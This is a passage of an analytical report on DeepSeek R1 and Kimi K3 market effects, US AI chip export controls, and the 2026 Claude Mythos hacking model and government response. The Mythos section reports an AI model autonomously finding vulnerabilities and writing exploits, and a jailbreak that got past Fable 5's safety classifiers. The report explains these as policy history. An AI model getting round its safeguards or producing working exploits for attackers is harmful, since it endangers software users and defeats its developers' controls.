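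Token shares also exaggerate how much business the four labs lost. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, according to a study that Taboga cites. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, and all the other tokens had come from open models, the four labs would have received about 70% of the money for their 23% of the tokens.

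### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the broad stock indices fell almost exactly as much as they had after R1.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
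| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that compete directly with Moonshot, fell the most in July. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models but earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares barely moved.

Taboga argues that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 suggested that a good model might need much less computing power. Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of AI capabilities, but unlike R1, it was not cheap, at $15 per million output tokens. Running the index's tests on Kimi K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. Kimi K3 was therefore mainly bad news for companies selling similar models.

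The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows how far R1 would have pushed down their share prices. The July figures also cover two trading days instead of one. Chip stocks were falling more widely over those two days, and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed. The identical 1.5% falls in the S&P 500 may well be a coincidence.

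Kimi K3's launch also showed why a cheaper or better model can increase the demand for chips. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%. It credited more efficient software for the cuts, but wrote in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that meeting demand would still take more computing power.

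### What the market got right and wrong

Investors were right that R1 was important for the price of AI. Capable models became much cheaper and available from many more suppliers, which helped the companies that use AI. Competition eventually reduced the leading labs' share of use on OpenRouter. But investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the shares they sold out of fear were mostly in chip makers.

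The sellers were wrong about chips, at least for the following eighteen months. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument to theirs, calling R1 a "punctuation event" that showed better algorithms could replace raw computing power. Better algorithms can do this for a single model of a given quality, but labs can also use the savings to train a better model. The cost of running AI was also falling across the industry before R1.

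Selling on 27 January was not necessarily foolish, since R1 may have made a fall in chip demand more likely, even though demand never fell. But the quick rebound suggests that many investors reacted before working out how cheaper AI would affect demand.

Public attention to DeepSeek faded almost as fast as the panic. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts by Bluesky users in 17 academic and AI-related communities. Mentions of DeepSeek peaked around R1's release, higher than those of any other model family in the study, then fell to a low level and had not recovered by August 2026.

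Cheap open-weight reasoning models have remained available, but that probably depended only modestly on R1. Meta and Mistral had been publishing weights for years, and Alibaba had released an early open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024. Without R1, a comparable open model would probably have appeared within months. Other labs may have published their weights sooner because of R1, and it is very unlikely that DeepSeek would have become famous without it.

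## DeepSeek R1, US chip export controls and the idea of a race with China

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, and DeepSeek trained R1 under those restrictions. Within ten days of R1's release, American policy researchers were citing it both as proof that the controls had backfired and as a reason to tighten them. Much of the policy they were arguing about predated R1, as did the idea of a race between the two countries.

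### The first rules and the H800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the first rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and they took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. They required licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications. It justified the rules by saying that China was using such chips to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

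The rules covered a chip only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast processors to China as long as the links between them were slow.

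| Nvidia chip | Processing performance (approximate) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Could China buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | From late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Not before 2026 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | In 2023, until October |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | From early 2024 to April 2025, then with a licence |
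| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | With a licence from January 2026 |

US officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report from a Washington think tank. The officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that met the rules. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny electrical fuses in them, which is how it made the A800. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

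Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not announce a fix until October 2023. In those twelve months Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips that few customers use for AI. Mondaq's *US Further Tightens Export Controls* (2023) explains that the revised rules dropped link speed as a criterion, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the controls to many more countries. The new rules were due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia in late October to comply at once.

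### Controls from December 2024 to November 2026

The Biden administration issued two more sets of restrictions shortly before R1 came out. In December 2024 it limited exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models quickly. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by two researchers at another think tank, objects that press reports had revealed the plan in July, giving Chinese companies five months to build up stocks.

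The second was the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and restricted exports of some models' weights. Exporters had 120 days from its publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so they never had to comply. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

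R1 probably had its greatest influence on US policy on the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision. The H20 scores just below a lower threshold of 2,400 in the revised rules. It has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it runs large models well but is poorly suited to training them. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek's model ran on Nvidia chips and said this had to end. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

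But Biden's officials had already discussed restricting the H20, and the new restriction lasted only three months. In July the Trump administration said it would license sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from them. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with a review of each application.

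The H200 licences come with conditions. Exporters cannot ship more than half as many chips to China as they sell to American customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list any remote users headquartered in China, Russia or six other places. Even so, a year after R1, the US government was willing to license a better chip than the H800, which DeepSeek said it had used to train its models.

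Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance reminding exporters that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence wherever they were located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement dated from 2023. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

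A US rule on renting access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance in total. About 760 H100s reach that limit. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million units. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

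| Date | Step | Effect on controls | Under way before R1? | Did officials cite DeepSeek's success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips for China | Tightened | Yes | No, R1 came later |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the A800 and H800 | Tightened | Yes | No, R1 came later |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Tightened | Yes | No, R1 came later |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tightened | Yes | No, R1 came later |
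| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tightened | Under discussion | Lutnick did in January, but the official reason did not mention it |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosened | Chip companies were already objecting | Not as the reason |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales resume | Loosened | No | Not as the reason |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Licences for the H200 | Loosened | No | Not in Trump's announcement or the rule's summary |
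| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Tightened | Yes, as a bill in Congress | Not in the press release |

The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in 2024, before R1, but the Senate had not acted on it. The November 2026 rule may therefore not have been a late response to R1, although analysts had asked for one in January 2025. According to NPR, the Trump administration resisted such rules until a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive a few days before the rule came out, after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had raised fears of Chinese influence. NPR had not verified the reports, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful.

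Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The government may have been planning it anyway, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as nearly ready a few days earlier. But the way officials drafted it suggests some urgency. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write.

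### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

If DeepSeek trained R1 on smuggled chips, the problem was how the export controls were enforced. If it bought the chips legally, the problem was where the government set the thresholds for restricting them. If it needed very few chips of any kind, controls on chips might be pointless.

DeepSeek had access to a large stock of chips through its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any export controls applied to them. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. CSIS notes that if the company had used H100s, it would have had a reason to lie, because telling the truth would have meant admitting to a breach of US law.

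The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. Of these 60,000 chips, all but the H100s could have been bought legally. But H100s are much faster than A100s and H20s, so they would have provided more than a third of the total processing performance. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, without providing evidence. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

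DeepSeek's own engineering is the best evidence for its account. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of V3's improvements are ways of getting the most out of chips with slow links. A company training on H100s would have had much less reason to make them. V3 also needed only 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the number that SemiAnalysis attributes to the company, and R1 added just 5% to the chip hours. DeepSeek therefore did not need H100s to train R1, although some Chinese news reports claimed that it had used them.

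DeepSeek may still have used smuggled chips for experiments or to serve its users. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s, but its industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are limited evidence of smuggling. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) treats Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's projected revenue as a sign that Chinese companies were using chips there. CSIS reports that Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to Singapore but shipped only 2% there. Some of the difference may come from smuggling and some from ordinary customers who pay through a Singapore office.

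DeepSeek, then, probably trained V3 and R1 on chips that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell. R1 is therefore good evidence against the 2022 thresholds, but poor evidence about whether a stricter control would work.

### Arguments for looser and stricter controls

On 29 January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who are short of chips have to learn to use them efficiently. Once China can make its own advanced chips, the article said, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. The article also mentioned that chips can be bought on the black market or rented abroad. It recommended that the United States compete through domestic investment and light regulation instead. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were among its donors.

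The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, drew the opposite conclusion the next day. It wanted the government to restrict the H20 and remote access, and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security better tools for catching smugglers. RAND's researchers also asked for limits on the H20 and more staff for the bureau. Both quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

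Brookings' argument depends on chip scarcity having caused DeepSeek's efficiency. RAND counters that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months for 12 years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 28 months before V3 came out, so by this trend a model as good as GPT-4 should have needed about an eleventh of the computing power. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's computing power, by common estimates, and was the better model. DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore roughly in line with the trend for a leading lab, and American labs with far more chips were becoming more efficient too. Scarcity probably explains some of DeepSeek's particular techniques, such as those for coping with slow links between chips, but not the overall gain.

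Brookings also has to assume that, with more chips, DeepSeek would have lost more by being less inventive than it gained from running extra experiments. This is hard to believe. RAND's researchers argue that if scarcity were good for AI research, start-ups with little computing power would be leading the field. CSIS adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. Export controls could therefore widen the American lead even if they did not slow China down.

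CSIS sees R1 as evidence of both failure and success for the export controls. DeepSeek benefited from the flawed thresholds in the 2022 controls, but when its app became popular, it suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thinks a lack of computing power is far more likely. CSIS is less consistent about how much the H800's slow links mattered. It says they explain Liang's remark that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. But it also reports that almost nobody smuggled H100s while the H800 was on sale, which would be strange if the H100 had been two to four times as useful.

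The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the controls, argued that Chinese labs would feel the 2023 rules mainly after 2025, because a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. This is plausible, but it also makes the case for controls hard to refute, since supporters can attribute any early Chinese success to the delay.

Later events have not settled the argument over export controls. Kimi K3's strong performance in July 2026 supports the critics' case, while Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after the launch, similar to DeepSeek's, supports the case for controls. Chinese labs could also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy H20s for most of this period, so they never faced the strict controls that RAND's researchers had in mind.

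### "AI's Sputnik moment"

Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025, but he welcomed it more than Americans had welcomed the Soviet satellite in 1957. As Brookings noted, he also called R1 "a profound gift to the world". His firm invests in AI start-ups, many of which benefit from free models.

The Foundation for American Innovation thought the comparison with Sputnik was exaggerated because R1 was within the range informed observers expected. It added that the United States had responded to Sputnik by creating NASA a year later, not by cancelling export controls on satellite equipment. R1 led to no comparable new institution. The Stargate investment plan was not a response to R1, because it had been in preparation for months before R1's release.

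Both the phrase "Sputnik moment" and the idea of an AI race with China were older than R1. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese investor who has worked on AI in both the US and China, used the phrase in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* for the shock in China when Google's program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to reach a world-leading level in some AI technologies by 2025. Competition with other countries was already a theme of the US federal documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff analysed. Much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is about a race with China. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

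American politicians and companies nevertheless found R1 useful for making political arguments. On 27 January Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March, responding to a White House request for ideas for an AI strategy, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It used this to argue for policies including federal protection from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls, including on the H20. Google warned that the existing export rules could hurt American cloud companies. All three companies had wanted similar policies before R1.

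The strategy, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025 and called for better enforcement of chip controls. That same month, the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Lutnick also cited the race in defending the sales, arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. Since officials can use the race to justify both restricting a chip and selling it, more talk of a race is little help in predicting which policy they will choose.

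Nobody seems to have published a count of race language before and after January 2025, and a simple comparison would be misleading because DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. If official documents mentioned a race with China twice as often in 2025 as in 2024, the new administration would explain the increase at least as well as the new model. The companies' letters have the same problem, because companies adapt their arguments to whoever is in office. A better test would compare what legislators from the same party said in the weeks just before and just after 27 January, or look at countries where the government did not change. It would also need placebo dates, such as the launch of a Huawei phone in August 2023, which American commentators also took as proof that the controls had failed.

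### The response in China

The Chinese government quickly embraced DeepSeek. On the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang. On 17 February he was among the technology executives who met President Xi Jinping. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi there that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. A state media outlet said that breaking through American restrictions was "not impossible".

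Chinese specialists were more cautious. Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said on 13 February that DeepSeek's success did not make computing power less important, and that China still could not obtain the most advanced chip technology. There were also reasons to doubt Ren's optimism. RAND's researchers note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components for Huawei, so some of Huawei's apparent progress depended on foreign factories. They also say Huawei's 2022 AI chip had only 1.2 times the performance of its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation.

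R1 seems to have given Chinese leaders more confidence in a policy they already had. The state had been funding domestic chip production for years. A 1-trillion-yuan ($139 billion) AI investment plan, mentioned by the Foundation for American Innovation, was announced within days of R1's release, too soon to be a response to it. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. R1's international success probably made this easier, though American threats to cut off supplies would have been reason enough.

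### R1's effect on policy

R1 clearly affected policy toward DeepSeek itself. Within weeks, Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the app, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices. The US Commerce Department later tested DeepSeek's models for security flaws and censorship. These actions would not have happened when they did without R1, but they applied to one company's products and had little effect on the supply of chips.

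R1's effect on the chip controls was small and mostly temporary. It may have brought forward the H20 restriction by some months, but the administration reversed that restriction in July 2025. Three of the five main policy steps that followed R1 loosened the controls, and by January 2026 Chinese companies could apply for chips that they could not legally buy when R1 came out. The controls were loosened because of lobbying by Nvidia and trade negotiations, not R1. In November 2025, for example, the United States suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

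R1 mostly gave critics and supporters of the export controls another argument for what they already wanted. Critics could say that DeepSeek had succeeded despite the controls, and supporters could say that it had succeeded before strict ones existed. The government's mistake over the H800 affected DeepSeek more than R1 affected the government, because the mistake let Nvidia legally sell China chips nearly as good as its best for about a year.

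## Claude Mythos and US government action in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Less than ten weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to the model's successors. Neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek R1 had led to anything like this. These events look much more like those in *AI 2027*, in which a few officials and company leaders decide what to do about one alarming model.

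### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance and had also written many exploits, which are working methods of using such flaws. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

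Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

Calling a product too dangerous to sell brings a company publicity, so tests by outsiders matter here. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps,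 compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

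### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI in May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June.

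The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft. The order also states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

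Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

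The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, that Fable had written code to demonstrate one exploit, but said that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, had produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. These claims come from one side of the dispute, but they are far more specific than anything officials published. On the public evidence,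 the jailbreak was not very dangerous.

The government may have cared more about how Anthropic behaved than about the flaw itself. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the concerns. That would explain the severe measures over a small flaw, since officials may have wanted to establish that a lab must withdraw a model when they ask.

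The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been lifted, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and a share of its computing power for their research.

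### Did this amount to licensing?

It probably did, in the literal sense, for 18 days. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to have an export licence, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they clearly applied already.

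In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues more broadly that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration. His best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

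In early August, the government finished the voluntary framework that the order required but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Two months later, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

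"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how much power the government had over the leading American labs that summer, but the procedure was less formal than the term suggests. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and a company can usually appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. However, there were only two cases, and OpenAI waited only twelve days. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

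### Which steps did Mythos cause?

The executive order does not mention Mythos or Anthropic. Conner writes that Mythos triggered it, but the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, describes it as a response to a new industry norm of giving trusted defenders access before the public, citing OpenAI's programme as the example. These explanations overlap because Project Glasswing followed the same norm.

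The timing and content of the order suggest that Mythos had a large influence on it. Anthropic worked with the government on the new approach for ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The order defines covered models by their hacking ability alone, although officials had worried for years about other risks, such as biological weapons.

The Commerce Department's AI centre had already been testing models before release, by voluntary agreement, since 2024, and more labs joined in the first week of May, according to Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. The new order mainly changed who was in charge, giving the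 security agencies much of the work that a civilian office had been doing.

Officials tied the action of 12 June to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, but its immediate causes were Amazon's report and the quarrel that followed. The Defense Department had already been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. If a company on better terms with the administration had released the same model with the same flaw, officials might well have phoned it instead of sending a letter.

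Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that even the executive order was no real shift, because the administration had always preferred broad executive discretion to ordinary rules. This is a reasonable account of how the government acted, but it doesn't explain why a president who had promised to leave AI companies alone began asking for their models before release. Mythos is the best available explanation for that change.

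### A jump in hacking ability

Whether Mythos broke a trend depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend that models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

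The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be very good at it, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but earlier models were already good. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked code for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos, and their lead developer saw no sign that it was better than their previous tools.

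Mythos may not have been a jump in general ability. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) cites outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch AI's broad index, but on Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of progress in two months. A commenter on the article pointed out that both figures start from Anthropic's data, so they are not independent. Todd thinks Anthropic had either been catching up after a slow period or had made an unusually large training run, which it could not repeat every few months. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the company's previous best model, which fits the second explanation.

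There is also little sign that progress in hacking sped up permanently, because Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and was only modestly better at hacking.

Mythos came earlier than *AI 2027* forecast. In the scenario, OpenBrain shows officials a model in February 2027 that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans, and it also decides not to release it. Anthropic announced Mythos ten months before that date. Overall progress was slightly slower than in the scenario, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues underestimated how soon hacking would become a problem relative to everything else.

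### More known flaws, and few fixes

Any effect on software security should appear in public vulnerability records. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. This apparent break may not be due to the model alone, because Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A fairer test would compare these organisations with others that spent as much on an older model.

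Recorded security flaws across all software also rose sharply, passing 100,000 for the year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, as the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many models could find flaws by then, so the annual total is weak evidence of Mythos's own effect.

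Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. But the total has doubled, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities include about 1,400 that attackers have used, while the 2025 total would have included fewer than 700. However, most of the newly recorded flaws were already in the software, and developers can only fix the ones they know about.

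Maintainers have so far fixed few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4%, though the ledger may be missing some fixes. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported. The small teams that maintain much of the world's free software presumably lack that capacity.

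### Why the government could act so fast

| Event | US government action | Delay | How long the action lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Executive order on AI safety | 11 months | Under 15 months |
| DeepSeek R1's release | Licence requirement for the H20 chip | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Mythos Preview's announcement | Executive order on early access | 8 weeks | Still in force after 6 months |
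| Fable 5's release | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days | 18 days |

The delays are only roughly comparable because officials never formally cited R1 as their reason for restricting the H20. But the difference between eleven months and three days is too large to be explained by the imperfect comparison.

In June 2026, the government could act in three days without a new law because one American company controlled Fable 5 and ran it on computers that the company could switch off. Nobody could have recalled R1 this way after DeepSeek published its weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework was never meant for Chinese labs and also does not restrict open models after their release. If an open model matched Mythos at hacking, a letter to its developer would do very little to stop people from using it.

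The decisions were about as concentrated as those in the OpenAI board crisis. A few phone calls apparently stopped a presidential signing, and one report by Amazon researchers led to a model being withdrawn worldwide. As in the board crisis, the most dramatic decision did not last. But Altman returned with more power than his opponents, whereas Anthropic got its models back only after making changes and new promises. OpenAI's caution with GPT-5.6 suggests that the other labs noticed.

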